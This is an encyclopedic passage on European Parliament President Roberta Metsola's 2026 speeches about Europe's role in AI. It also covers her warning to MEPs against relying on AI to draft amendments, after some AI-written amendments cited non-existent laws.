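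On 26 August 2026, Metsola spoke at the Rimini Meeting, an annual political and cultural event in Italy. Much of the press coverage was about red tape, because she agreed with Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, that Europe needed more "common-sense solutions". Metsola's example was the EU's new packaging rules, which had taken effect two weeks before, according to Euractiv's *Metsola begrüßt Melonis „gesunden Menschenverstand"*. She did not mention the AI Act, so it would be wrong to quote her complaint about "rigid and counterproductive burdens" as a comment on it.

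Later in *Europe represents an opportunity for our children*, Metsola (2026) said that Europe would not be "a mere spectator" in the global AI race and that its perspective was "neither American nor Chinese". She added that it was "a perspective the world needs". In the official English text, she says that Europe can "give life" to the debate, while the Italian quotation in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* has "un'anima" (a soul).

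This is the closest she is known to have come since 2023 to repeating her prediction, but it is a weaker claim, because the world can need a perspective without adopting it. Other parts of the speech are more familiar. "In Europe, we do things our own way" recalls the line from June 2023 about taking the lead, and she again wanted Europe "not to fear the future, but to shape it". She also said that people must remain the ultimate goal.

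On 4 November she applied that idea to her own colleagues, saying at an event on AI in Parliament's work that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). According to Stanciuc, she said the same of legal research and the judgement that hard decisions need. Officials had seen a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, Parliament's secretary-general, said an AI tool had given one member wrong legal advice, which Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove.

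The warning fits her closing remark in June 2023 that judgement cannot be digitised. She also wanted voters to know when lawmakers have used AI. The AI Act already requires similar openness from companies whose chatbots talk to the public, but no rule yet makes members of Parliament disclose their use of AI for speeches, questions or amendments. Parliament's staff have had to label such work since 2024. New guidelines are being prepared, and Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to make them binding on members.
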